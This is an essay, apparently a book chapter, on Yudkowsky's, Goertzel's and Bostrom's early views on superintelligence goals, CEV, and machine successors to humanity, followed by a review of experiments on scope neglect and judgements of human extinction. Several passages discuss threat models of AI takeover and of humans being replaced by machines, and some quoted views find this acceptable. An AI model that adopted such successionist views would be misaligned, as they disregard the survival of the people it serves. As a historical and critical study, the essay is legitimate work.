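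Yudkowsky's skill in argument made things worse. According to a reader's summary of the fourth post in *The final book of rationality* (2018), someone on a transhumanist mailing list wrote in 1996 that nobody should develop an AI without a control system to watch it. Yudkowsky was so good at defeating such arguments that he took his victories as support for his own idea. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he called this motivated scepticism: people ask "Am I allowed to believe?" about conclusions they like and "Am I forced to believe?" about those they dislike. He thought he would have found the gap in his own position if he had examined it as critically as he examined other people's.

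### What was wrong with the logic

*The Sheer Folly* deals with the argument from no initial goals, in which the possibility that nothing has value cancels out. Yudkowsky now saw that he had imagined value as a kind of stuff, of which a meaningless universe contains none. The cancellation works just as well if every option is worth 100. Let p be the probability that the options differ in value, and c the value they all share if they don't. Then:

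EV(a) = p · V(a) + (1 − p) · c

With the earlier figures of 10 for building a superintelligence and 4 for refraining, and with p at 0.1, the totals are 1 and 0.4 if c is 0, and 91 and 90.4 if c is 100. The gap is 0.6 both times. Only differences between options matter, so any case in which all the options tie drops out of the calculation, whether or not life has meaning. Someone who would rather not die doesn't think the options tie, even if she's convinced that the universe has no purpose, so her case doesn't drop out.

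Yudkowsky thought his more serious error was about the word "right". He had assumed that some chain of logic could compel any mind to act, and that this was what people mean when they call an action right. But if an argument did compel every possible mind to torture children, people would call that a terrible fact about minds, not proof that torture had been right all along.

Yudkowsky began to revise his view because he felt obligated to Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalled wondering in 2000 whether some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. On his own premises he could have dismissed that preference, since nothing would be right or wrong if life was meaningless. But Atkins would probably prefer to live, and Yudkowsky didn't want Atkins to regret having helped him. He therefore began to work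 out a fallback morality that programmers could write into a machine.

Yudkowsky wrote that his reasons for doing this didn't matter at all, only the practice he got in thinking in technical detail about how to give a machine a morality. That is true of the engineering, but his reasons are relevant to a dispute about attachment. His concern for Atkins led him to examine the part of the problem he had been able to ignore under his theory, and there he found that the theory was wrong, although the concern itself was not evidence about how superintelligences behave.

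### The end of the old plan

Yudkowsky was slow to admit his error. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he wrote that Friendly AI began as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". This let him concede a 10 per cent chance that he had been wrong, and later 20, without facing one large mistake. He also kept most of his strategy, including his plan to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money.

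According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a science fiction story Yudkowsky was trying to write finally changed his mind. The plot involved an unthinking physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen. He already had two other examples of things that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection, and with a third he could generalise. He called them all optimization processes, meaning processes that squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities.

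Yudkowsky had associated the word "goal" with a mind that wants something and can ask whether it should. An optimization process needn't have such a mind. It predicts the outcomes of possible actions, ranks those outcomes, and acts to bring about the highest-ranked one, which could be a universe full of paperclips. Greater intelligence makes it better at achieving that outcome but doesn't change the ranking.

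He then looked back at the AI design he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that it would have killed everyone and filled the reachable universe with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. That is roughly what one would expect of a machine that collects resources for a purpose it never discovers. In the Shiva-Singularity, people were supposed to die for something better, but this machine would have killed them to make empty computers.

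*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* places this discovery in late 2002. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never emotionally believed that failure was possible. He wore his seat belt because he knew that he could die, but he had treated the Future as indestructible. Even after he took up Friendly AI, he had felt about failure much as a teenager feels about car accidents, as something that could happen in principle. In late 2002 his "childhood technophilia finally broke", and he decided that he wasn't ready to write code. He also refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him.

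Yudkowsky suspected that other AI researchers had a similar blind spot. He thought that when they said safety work would only let a less careful project win, the prospect of being beaten felt real to them but the prospect of killing six billion people didn't. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued in the comments that making an AI friendly would probably take longer than building the first powerful one, so anyone who finished the safety work before building an AI was unlikely to win the race. This forecast about competitors could be correct regardless of what Legg feared. Another reader replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome.

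### Checking his memory

These posts are Yudkowsky's own recollections, written to teach, and nearly every one draws a lesson about rationality. Together they read like a conversion story, and one title includes the word "awakening". He wrote that he found his old writing too painful to reread, that people who had been there had already corrected him once, and that he wasn't sure of the order or years of the events. One commenter remembered the change as having mostly happened about a year earlier. Another quoted an email from 9 December 2002 and couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky had written it before or after his great realisation. The text has also been revised, since the later book edition, the source of most of the wording above, describes Eliezer2001 making plans for "MIRI", a name the institute took only in 2013.

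Yudkowsky's older texts support his later account of his love of intelligence. In the *Principles* he called intelligence "the essence of morality" and wrote of its sovereignty. He thought that if humanity was too young to understand the ultimate grounds for choosing, nothing was left but "the appreciation of intelligence". He considered making these statements more precise, but decided that every attempt missed the point. In 2008 he confessed to this refusal to define his terms. His account of his technophilia also matches the *Principles* in a small detail. His father used to say that present-day regulators would have banned cars to protect the saddle industry, and Yudkowsky used the same example there against Luddites.

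His early writings fit less well with his later claim that he had seen movement towards superintelligence as "a pure good without a hint of danger". In 1998 he had written that if superintelligences needed our atoms and didn't value us, "we're dead", and he had called their treatment of people a coin flip. The two accounts are consistent if "danger" means the risk of a bad outcome. The younger Yudkowsky knew that everyone might die, but in most of the cases he took seriously, either the machines would be right to kill them or nothing would matter anyway. He had given little thought to a machine that would kill everyone by mistake. Someone who read only the 2008 posts would think him more naive than he was, and would miss how calmly he had accepted that everyone might die.

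The posts also make the change look more solitary than it was. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, the thought about people who would rather not die simply occurs to Yudkowsky in 2000. But Bostrom had urged him in December 1998 to have superintelligences built to value human survival, and Fabulich had objected in March 1999 to being used for spare parts. The posts do include critics, and Yudkowsky names one, Emil Gilliam, who asked whether his idea of AI stayed too close to the human mind. But he doesn't name the person who asked how he knew that superintelligence would be moral, and mentions that person mostly to show that his own cleverness kept him from listening.

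Yudkowsky also did not conclude that he had cared too little about people. He wrote that he didn't regret having wanted, as a teenager, to make everyone smarter. He denied that his liking for intelligence was his "ultimate flaw", because he thought it couldn't have misled him if he had held his own position to a high enough standard. By his account, he reached his conclusion because he loved intelligence, and he failed to reject it because his standards were too low. A love of humanity could mislead somebody in the same way. But Bostrom and Fabulich openly said that they wanted to survive, which gave them a reason to look for the gap in an argument that Yudkowsky very much wanted to be true.

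## Three proposals of 2004 for what should outlast present-day humans

Once Yudkowsky stopped believing that a superintelligence would find the right goals by itself, he had to say what its goals should be. In 2004 he, Goertzel and Bostrom each wrote about what ought to survive the arrival of superhuman minds. None of them insisted that human bodies survive. Goertzel wanted to preserve joy, growth and choice, Yudkowsky wanted to preserve what people would value if they were wiser, and Bostrom wanted to preserve the conscious enjoyment of life.

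### Goertzel: joy, growth and choice

In February 2004, Goertzel asked in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* what would count as a good outcome. He took the word "Transcension" from a novel by Damien Broderick and used it for any fundamental change that technology brings to life and mind, whether fast or slow.

Goertzel started with happiness. A machine that maximised only happiness might fill the universe with "a single massive wave of universal orgasmic joy" and leave no room for thought or life as we know them. He therefore added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But a machine maximising both could painlessly kill unhappy or unproductive minds and replace them with better ones, and he thought humans were "basically begging to be transcended". So he added choice, and called the result Voluntary Joyous Growth.

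Nobody can maximise three things at once, so the machine has to weigh them against one another. When two beings' wishes conflict, it favours the one whose choice produces more happiness and growth in the universe. If a woman wants to keep the atoms in her body and a superintelligence wants to compute with them, the machine could easily favour the superintelligence.

Goertzel put little weight on attachment to what already exists. After reading a draft, Philip Sutton pointed out that the list omitted preserving existing things, a value Goertzel then named Nostalgia. Goertzel was fond of his family, his pets, his Jimi Hendrix CDs and Saturday mornings in bed. He thought people should be free to keep such things but saw no intrinsic value in maintaining the past. He expected the universe to have room for both old and new patterns, but if it ever filled up, he would choose growth.

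He even found beauty in what he called the "Tao of Speciecide", in which a species recognises that its time has come and ends itself gracefully. He admitted being "intentionally outrageous" and said he would never act against his own species. He described his wish for humanity to survive as "a very strong personal bias", because he didn't know whether its survival was best. He was ready to act on this loyalty but kept it out of his judgement of what was best.

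Goertzel instead trusted the idea of an attractor, a pattern that a changing system tends to settle into from many different starting points. He thought that joy, growth and choice were attractors in the universe. He also expected abstract principles to survive when an AI repeatedly rewrites itself, whereas a specific rule such as "Don't kill humans" probably wouldn't. Their durability may be a practical reason for choosing such principles, but it doesn't show that they are good. Goertzel himself thought a lust for power would also persist, because it is simple and abstract. He conceded that the choice of first principles is ultimately not rational, and that as a modern American he was projecting his own culture onto the future.

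### An AI Buddha or an AI Big Brother

Goertzel saw two ways forward. One was an "AI Buddha" that would follow Voluntary Joyous Growth and improve itself without limit. Its makers would teach it the principle by example and scolding, and also build the principle into its workings. In Novamente, the AI system he was developing, many semi-autonomous agents share a store of knowledge. The process that forms new concepts could, for example, earn a reward for concepts that contain new patterns and that the system finds pleasant to think about.

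An "AI Big Brother" would be only somewhat smarter than people and would not improve itself. It would watch everyone and stop them from developing dangerous technology, perhaps by scanning their brains for thoughts about self-modifying AI. Goertzel disliked this option, but he could imagine a utopia of small city-states under the AI's protection, and he thought it might be the best choice if nobody soon worked out how self-improving AIs behave. He wanted researchers to experiment with AIs below human level and explain their findings to the public before anyone chose between the two options, and the last step of his plan was to "hope for the best".

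He doubted that anyone could guarantee people the chance to go on living on Earth as they do now. That left three ways to proceed with an AI Buddha, and he chose to persuade people that the risk was acceptable rather than lie about the guarantee or launch the machine against most people's will.

The obvious danger is that the principle is wrong or leaves something out. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, May 2004) criticized people who want to program "Four Great Moral Principles" into an AI and never ask what happens if they got them wrong. Goertzel's three principles are open to the same complaint, though Yudkowsky didn't name him. Yudkowsky pictured human psychology as a sum of drives, U₁ to U₂₄₅. A programmer who transferred only the first ten would get a machine that disregarded the rest, and people would scream.

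Goertzel had already explained why he didn't want to start from the whole of human psychology. He thought people's shared ideals contain delusions, such as belief in God, which most people consider a good part of human nature but he considered harmful. In his view, an AI guided by Voluntary Joyous Growth was more likely to help people become wiser than one that began with their present beliefs. If people would be happier with an AI modelled on human ideals, and chose to have one, his AI would build it for them. But this reply works only if his three principles are right, which Yudkowsky questioned.

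### Yudkowsky: what people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky wanted the machine to work out its goals from people. He explained the idea with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky used the word, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this to everybody and to much harder questions:

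1. The AI models the minds of the people now alive, in as much detail as it needs.
2. It works out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together.
3. It estimates how uncertain these predictions are, how far each person's wishes contradict one another, and how hard it would be to explain the result to that person today.
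4. It looks for agreement. This isn't a majority vote, since a strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60 per cent.
5. It lets the shared wishes rewrite or replace the machine, possibly with something that isn't a CEV at all.

If the AI finds nothing coherent that humanity wants, it shuts down safely. This resembles the voting clause Bostrom suggested in 1998, except that here the AI predicts how wiser versions of the voters would decide.

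Yudkowsky set out to defend "humans, the future of humankind, and humane nature". By "humane" he meant what people, being human, wish they were. He valued the lives and liberties of the six billion people then alive, as well as love, laughter, fairness and "juvenile mischief". But he didn't ask people to stay as they were.

In 1998 Yudkowsky had dismissed human goals as genetic puppet strings. He now wrote that every statement about what we should care about comes from a human brain, and that this doesn't devalue it. He trusted people's "Yuck" reaction to an imagined future, but he didn't treat every such reaction as final. He was certain that something about the future would horrify people of the present however well things went, just as the America of 2000 would have disgusted most abolitionists of 1800. The AI he proposed would have to predict which horrors would fade as people learned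 more and which would remain. Similarly, if Fred wants to murder Steve but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the AI should disregard the wish to murder.

An attachment to humanity therefore counts under CEV if it would survive reflection. The procedure also favours humans from the start, because the AI consults only them. Yudkowsky would let the majority of extrapolated humans decide whether to give chimpanzees citizenship in the next round. Women would have reason to object if only men voted on women's suffrage, even if the men reached the right answer, and the same objection applies here.

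### What if people aren't nice?

Yudkowsky's own main worry was that only a fifth of humanity might be nice, or become nice on reflection. The other four fifths could then let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He called this "a real possibility". The possibility made Christian Rovner, a list member, uncomfortable because he thought some things should be wrong whatever the majority says. Yudkowsky replied that a machine could learn about inalienable rights only from people who believe in them, and that programmers who wrote their own list into the machine would be taking over the world. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

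He was prepared to let a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. Programmers could stop the process but not direct it. If the answer was no, they might try another definition of what humanity wants, up to about three in all. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. The veto protects people from an outcome that horrifies the judge, provided that the judge is decent and the horror would not fade.

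LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition* gives the further objection that humans share many inherited goals but differ widely in their ethics, so there is no strong reason to expect their values to converge. Yudkowsky thought hatreds would tend to cancel out, like those between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, would add up. This works for feuds in which both sides have a say. But if nearly everyone despised machines or animals, no opposing hatred would cancel theirs, because the AI doesn't consult machines or animals.

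### Bostrom: intelligence without enjoyment

Bostrom announced *The Future of Human Evolution* on SL4 in the autumn of 2004. He had left the essay half written since 2001, according to a reply by another member, Michael Wilson (2004). It disputes the comfortable assumption that evolution leads to ever more valuable kinds of life, and describes two ways minds could become more capable while everything worth caring about disappears.

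In the first, people upload their minds and can then hire specialised modules that do arithmetic, write or make decisions better than they can. People who insist on doing these things themselves lose out to those who don't. Standard modules replace more and more of each mind, until the economy contains very intelligent systems but possibly nobody who is conscious.

In the second scenario, the workers may still be conscious, but they have no fun. Bostrom suggested that humour, art and play may have evolved partly to show off qualities that are hard to fake. If future minds can inspect one another directly, they may no longer need such displays, and endless dull work may succeed instead. He called minds that still enjoy themselves "eudaemonic", after the Greek word for flourishing.

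A very small disadvantage would be enough to eliminate them. Suppose that eudaemonic minds begin with a thousand times the wealth of the minds that only work, but spend a little of it on fun, so that their wealth grows by 4 per cent a year instead of 5. The time t until the workers are a thousand times richer is then:

(1.05 / 1.04)ᵗ = 1,000,000, so t ≈ 1,440 years

A yearly tax of just under 1 per cent on the workers' wealth would stop this, but only if someone could collect it everywhere. Bostrom therefore thought that under some conditions the only remedy was a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level that could make enjoyment affordable.

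Such an authority could become a tyranny that nobody can escape. Bostrom answered that a singleton needn't be a dictatorship. It could be a democratic world government, a benevolent superintelligence, or even a widely shared moral code that includes ways to enforce it. This makes the idea less alarming, but it doesn't ensure that people would get one of the better kinds.

Bostrom trusted people's ordinary sense that humour, love, games and friendship make life worth living, and was wary of the feeling that whatever wins must be better. Goertzel thought an ethical principle was better, other things being equal, if it fitted the direction in which the universe develops. If Bostrom's scenarios are realistic, that development could lead to minds that enjoy nothing. Hanson was more willing than Bostrom to accept the descendants that competition produces.

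### Existential risk and worthy successors

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom had defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition doesn't mention humans, so the replacement of humans by intelligent machines would not necessarily meet it.

| Outcome | Existential catastrophe? |
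|---|---|
| Everyone dies, and no intelligent life from Earth remains | Yes |
| Everyone dies, and worthy machine successors flourish | No |
| Everyone dies, and machines flourish but feel nothing | Yes, if losing conscious life counts as losing the potential |
| People survive but can never develop any further | Yes, if they could have achieved far more |

The outcome in the third row is close to what Bostrom called a "whimper", in which a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value, as in his evolutionary scenarios. The second row is more surprising, because by this definition machines could kill every human being without causing an existential catastrophe, as long as they went on to do well enough. The killing could still be wrong, just as an ordinary murder is wrong without being an existential catastrophe. But somebody who cared only about reducing existential risk would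 have no reason to prevent the killing.

Bostrom (2009) later distinguished two ways *Homo sapiens* could end. The species could die out without a meaningful replacement, or it could develop into new forms of life. Machines that kill people and then flourish fit neither description neatly, because they are a replacement, but the people they kill haven't developed into anything.

The 2002 definition of existential risk is less tied to humans than some readers thought. Goertzel (2015), reviewing Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, described existential risk as the possible annihilation of the human race, and thought Bostrom was mainly trying to benefit beings fairly close to current humans. That may be true of the book's emphasis, but the 2002 definition doesn't require it.

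### A civilisation that may feel nothing

In one hypothetical future, a thousand years from now, machines have spread across the galaxy. They trade, prove theorems and build on an enormous scale. No humans are left, and nobody knows whether the machines are conscious.

If the machines are conscious, joyful and free, Goertzel should be pleased, especially if the last humans chose to give way. If they feel nothing, there is growth but no happiness, and presumably no choice of the kind he meant, since he wanted choice for sentient beings. But even this civilisation isn't clearly bad by his principle, because he proposed to weigh happiness and growth against each other. If it scores 100 for growth and 0 for happiness and choice, while a modest human civilisation scores 20 for each, the unfeeling machines score higher with equal weights, by 100 to 60. Multiplying the scores would reverse the result,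 giving the machines 0 and the humans 8,000, but Goertzel suggested a weighted average.

Bostrom's verdict on a civilisation of machines depends on whether they are conscious and feel enjoyment. Unfeeling machines would fulfil his first scenario, and conscious machines that only work would fulfil his second. If the machines have friends, jokes and music, and enjoy them, then nothing in the essay's account of value makes their civilisation worse for containing no humans, leaving aside how the humans disappeared.

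Yudkowsky's procedure gives no answer until somebody runs it. The AI would work out what the people of 2004 would think of a future populated by machines if they understood it. Their horror might fade if it came only from the machines' unfamiliar appearance. It would more likely last if they learned that the machines felt nothing or had killed everyone's grandchildren. But Yudkowsky couldn't promise this result, and he thought that writing it into the AI in advance would defeat the purpose of the procedure.

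### Is consciousness worth keeping?

SL4 members argued about this kind of case after Bostrom announced his essay. Jeff Medina thought removing qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as what pain is like, would gain nothing. He pointed out that blind people have no competitive advantage over sighted people. On 1 October, Wilson answered that subjective experience as humans know it is a by-product of poor insight into our own minds, and that a perfectly rational design without it would always be more efficient.

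Wilson still wanted to keep consciousness. He wrote that evolution had made "a hell of a mess" but had also produced the conscious self, which people consider uniquely valuable. He saw no need to maximise efficiency once somebody had dealt with the problem of competition, and asked, "what's the hurry?" This separates the question of whether consciousness is useful from the question of whether it is good. The first question still matters to Bostrom's scenario of mindless modules, because competition would favour removing consciousness only if it reduced efficiency. Neither man had much evidence on this question. Wilson gave reasons to think that human brains are inefficient, but not that feeling makes them so.

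Another member, Sebastian Hagen, said that one of the first things he might do after uploading was turn himself into an all-work-and-no-fun mind. He wanted to pursue "whatever has objective moral relevance". He didn't know what that was, so he wanted more intelligence to look for it. Yudkowsky had made almost exactly this argument in 1998, but now he wrote that "the problem word is 'objective'". Wilson warned that rational minds would probably regard such an agent as a time bomb.

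Hagen asked why humour, love, art and the other activities on Bostrom's list were relevant to the value of human life. Wilson asked what else human life consisted of. Hagen also questioned people's right to call a society morally insignificant when they can't understand it. This objection is a good reason to be cautious about judging machines whose feelings may be very unlike ours, but it doesn't count against Bostrom's judgement of a society with no feelings at all. Wilson replied that people still have to decide which future to aim for.

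Peter McCluskey asked whether anyone should be upset if fully informed people chose to become minds without subjective experience. Wilson's answer raised a problem for CEV, in which the AI predicts a person's wishes by imagining a series of improved versions of that person. One of the improvements might remove something precious, such as consciousness, in a way that the earlier version can't recognise and the later version doesn't report. Yudkowsky had suggested that wishes too remote for people to understand today should have more power to block changes than to impose them, but a remote version that doesn't miss what it lost won't block the change. Two days after writing the essay, he had also downgraded his rules about influence to guesses that might not belong in the AI's starting design. Wilson wanted the AI itself to watch for such losses as a neutral party, which it could do only if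 it already knew which losses would matter to people.

### Goertzel's later criticism of Yudkowsky

Wilson also called Goertzel's readiness to experiment "recklessness" and "unforgivable". Goertzel thought that only experiments could show how self-modifying AIs behave, and he still doubted that Yudkowsky's plan was practical. His main complaint in February 2004 had been that no AI could radically improve itself and still hold on to something as complicated as human ideals. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, Goertzel (2005) called ideas like CEV "highly science-fictional". He suspected that before anyone could build such a machine, humans would have handed power to their "constructed descendants" or realised that they never had it.

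Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, proposed an alternative way of choosing an AI's goals, which he called "more modest" than CEV in a second post two days later. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, the AI would search for a single set of goals and beliefs that is consistent, compact, supported by evidence and similar to the sets people already have. Goertzel objected that CEV might produce results very far from people's actual goals. An Alignment Forum entry reports that he also felt CEV deprived people of an essential part of being human, resolving their inconsistencies themselves. To avoid these problems, he was willing to keep more of humanity's bad side. In 2012 he renamed the idea Coherent Blended Volition because readers had mistaken it for an averaging of everyone's values.

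In 2004 Goertzel refused to start from what most people believe, because most people believe in God. By 2010 his emphasis had changed considerably, and he was defending people's present goals against Yudkowsky's idealised ones, although the requirement for evidence might still remove some beliefs he considered delusions.

Goertzel, Bostrom and Yudkowsky later disagreed mainly about how likely superintelligence was to kill everyone. In his 2015 review, Goertzel accepted that this was possible but said that Bostrom and Yudkowsky repeatedly treated "possible" as "likely". They argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. Goertzel replied that your head could in principle spontaneously turn into a three-headed robot chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about that. He granted that a mind picked at random might well not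 care about humans, but said that the minds people build and teach won't be random. He also disliked Bostrom's remark that in a fast takeoff "the game is already lost" before anyone notices, and asked why people should see the creation of new minds as a game of "Us versus Them".

He was right that a list of possible minds doesn't give their probabilities. But minds can be dangerous without being random, if engineers choose their goals badly or training produces goals that nobody intended. People who may lose their lives also have an ordinary reason to think in terms of "us", whatever they feel about machines.

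In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), Goertzel replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calling its conclusion "a tremendous failure of imagination". He recalled that Yudkowsky visited his company in 2000 and urged him to slow down, but also showed him a programming language Yudkowsky was developing to create AI. Goertzel later became head of research at the Singularity Institute, and the two parted in friendly disagreement. Like Moravec, he spoke of "mind children", and he wanted many people to raise them in the open instead of leaving the work to a small elite. Clark, who remembered both men from a mailing list of the late 1990s, sided with Goertzel in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong* (2025). A reader of Goertzel's post objected that Yudkowsky and Soares predict disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like the present ones, but don't call beneficial superintelligence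 impossible.

Goertzel's new evidence was that intelligence and kindness tend to go together. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and also more compassionate, humans extend their compassion further than other mammals do, and training can influence how language models behave. But humans, the most intelligent mammals, also run factory farms. Mammals nurse their young and often live in groups, which could explain their compassion even if intelligence plays no part, and a machine has no such history unless its makers find a substitute.

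His reassurance is also hard to reconcile with his earlier views. In 2025 he relied on people giving AIs "some version of human value system" at the start. But in 2004 he had doubted that human ideals could survive repeated self-improvement, and in 2015 he still agreed that an AI with human-friendly goals would probably stop pursuing them if it could modify itself freely. If those doubts were right, raising the mind children well would protect people only while the machines still resembled the ones people had raised.

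## Experiments on feeling and judgement about human extinction

In 1998 Yudkowsky thought that evolved feelings led people to overvalue human survival. By 2006 he worried that people felt too little about the prospect of human extinction. He explained why in his chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He had asked the members of SL4 and the extropians' chat list to check a draft for gross mistakes in an email headed *Two draft papers*.

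### Calm as a symptom

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) describes people who would never hurt a child, but who respond to a danger to everyone by saying that "maybe the human species doesn't really deserve to survive". The same people would take offence at a proposal to kill every member of the Democratic Party, and would be horrified to learn that their child had cancer. Human extinction includes all of these deaths, yet they discuss it "with perfect calm". Yudkowsky thought they were judging a description instead of the event. The phrase "end of the world" comes from myths, novels and films, where an unhappy ending is a matter of taste.

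This is a charge about values, based on people's own standards. Someone who finds each of the deaths terrible needs a reason to accept all of them together. Moravec had one, since he expected the machines that came afterwards to make up for the loss. A person who thinks mostly of factory farms might also grieve for a child and still doubt that humanity does more good than harm. But someone who has no such reason, and would never say about Paris what they say about the species, is being inconsistent. Yudkowsky, who had once advised Singularitarians to think about extermination until it lost its "scare power", now treated the lack of fear as a symptom.

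He also described an experiment by Latané and Darley in which smoke came into a room under a door. When people were alone in the room, 75 per cent left to report the smoke, but only 10 per cent did when two actors sat there and ignored it. The usual explanation is that people who aren't sure whether they face an emergency look to others for clues, while trying to seem composed themselves. Members of a mailing list who pride themselves on facing the future calmly are in a similar position. However, the experiment concerns choices, and other people's calm is equally poor evidence for or against a fire.

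Yudkowsky called his remark about children and extinction "only an anecdotal observation". Nobody had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risks, so he relied on research about other subjects. In one study, Finucane and colleagues gave people information about technologies such as nuclear power. Information that raised people's estimate of the risks also lowered their estimate of the benefits, although nothing in it connected the two. People seemed to judge both by one overall feeling about the technology. Yudkowsky recognised this in himself. He had expected AI to bring the largest benefits of all, and it had given him "not the least anxiety" until he worked through the problems in detail.

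### Birds, lakes and lives

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence that feelings don't grow in proportion to numbers is an experiment about migrating birds, which mistake uncovered oil ponds for water and drown in them. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation*, essentially a reprint of their 1992 monograph, asked three groups what they would pay for nets over the ponds to prevent these deaths. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their mean answers were $80, $78 and $88.

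People show scope neglect when the size of a problem barely changes how much they would pay to solve it. Yudkowsky reported that the most widely accepted explanation came from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues. They thought that a question about saving birds from oil calls up an image of one exhausted bird soaked in oil, and that people put a price on that image. Kahneman and Knetsch had earlier suggested that people pay for the good feeling of having helped, and Harrison that they have a fixed sum in mind for any environmental cause. Yudkowsky thought grief was limited in the same way, because a brain can't feel a thousand times the grief of one funeral.

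At the first group's rate of four cents a bird, the third group would have offered $8,000 for nets, more than most people can spare. An offer of money therefore reflects a person's budget as well as their values. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, noted that economic theory predicts only that people will pay at least as much for more of something they want, not how much more. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Carson was defending surveys of this kind, and Exxon had sponsored the bird experiment as part of a collection of research critical of them.

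Carson had several complaints about the experiment. The participants filled in the forms themselves in Atlanta shopping malls, and many of them were young. They read that the deaths amounted to "much less than 1%" of the bird population, "less than 1%" or "about 2%", so anyone who went by the percentages had little reason to distinguish the first two. A few very large offers distorted the means, while the median was $25 in all three groups. When Carson left out the extremes, he found a statistically significant effect. His equation gives about $47 for a negligible share of the birds and $64 for 2%, which is roughly a third more for a hundred times as many birds. He still conceded that the study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity to the number of birds.

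Schkade and Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people, who thought aloud while an interviewer sat with them. From the smallest number of birds to the largest, the mean offers were $84, $62 and $122, and the medians were $25, $30 and $50. They found no significant difference, but their test ignored the order of the three numbers of birds. Carson took the order into account and found that the typical offer about doubled between the smallest number and the largest. He also re-examined another of the chapter's examples, in which Toronto residents would supposedly pay little more to clean up all of Ontario's polluted lakes than those in one region. Kahneman had presented a graph without a statistical test, and Carson read a 50 per cent difference from it.

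The evidence about human lives is mixed too. In a study that Yudkowsky cited, people would pay $3.78 to remove a risk of death from chlorinated drinking water, and $15.23, about four times as much, when the risk was 600 times as high. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) found that people thought saving a fixed number of lives did more good when fewer lives were at risk overall. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 or out of 250,000. But it repeated the first of the original studies three times and found the opposite effect each time, according to an online replication atlas's entry for the 1997 paper.

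Research on donations has had similarly uneven results. In one experiment, people offered about $15 for one needy child and $18 for twenty, which was not a significant difference. A replication on the research blog Data Colada found that people did offer significantly more for twenty. But *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, subtitled "an unsuccessful quest for scope sensitivity", tested a way of making donations increase with the number of people in need. Economists also disagree about how large the effect should be. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) defended a survey that had found a significant effect against critics who thought the effect was too small.

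People therefore do respond to numbers, but usually much less than proportionally. That is an error for anyone who believes that each life counts equally. Such a person should also be careful about whose lives they count, because feelings that don't scale to eight billion deaths won't scale to trillions of future minds either, human or not. Correcting for scope neglect makes extermination look much worse, but it can also make present people look negligible, which was Torres's complaint.

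### Eighty per cent or everybody

The experiments that Yudkowsky wanted came thirteen years after his draft. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said it would. They then tested a claim by the philosopher Derek Parfit about how bad people think it is. Participants compared three outcomes:

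- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Most participants ranked A best and C worst. The researchers asked these participants whether the difference in badness was greater between A and B or between B and C. The first difference involves four times as many deaths, but only the second includes the loss of humanity's whole future. Parfit thought the second was greater and expected most people to disagree with him. Schubert and colleagues say that people who judge the second difference to be greater find extinction "uniquely bad".

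Other participants read one of four variations. In the first, the victims were zebras, and in the second, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. The third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and said that humanity might recover if anyone survived. In the fourth, humanity reached a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without wars, crime or sadness, in A and also in B, once it had recovered. Among participants who ranked the outcomes as expected, the table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

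| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk. All the differences from the plain version were statistically significant except the American one for sterilisation and the one in the last column, where most people found extinction uniquely bad anyway. (The paper prints the same test statistic, 8.82, for the zebras in both countries. The British counts actually give about 20, so the apparent slip understates the result.)

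The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently. In the plain version, these were 17 per cent of the Britons and 34 per cent of the Oxford students. Some may have misread the question, and others may have thought it better for everybody to die than for a fifth to survive among the dead. Fewer students were left out when they read about the very good future, so the groups in the table aren't strictly comparable. If we count all the students, the share who found extinction uniquely bad still rises from 24 to 65 per cent.

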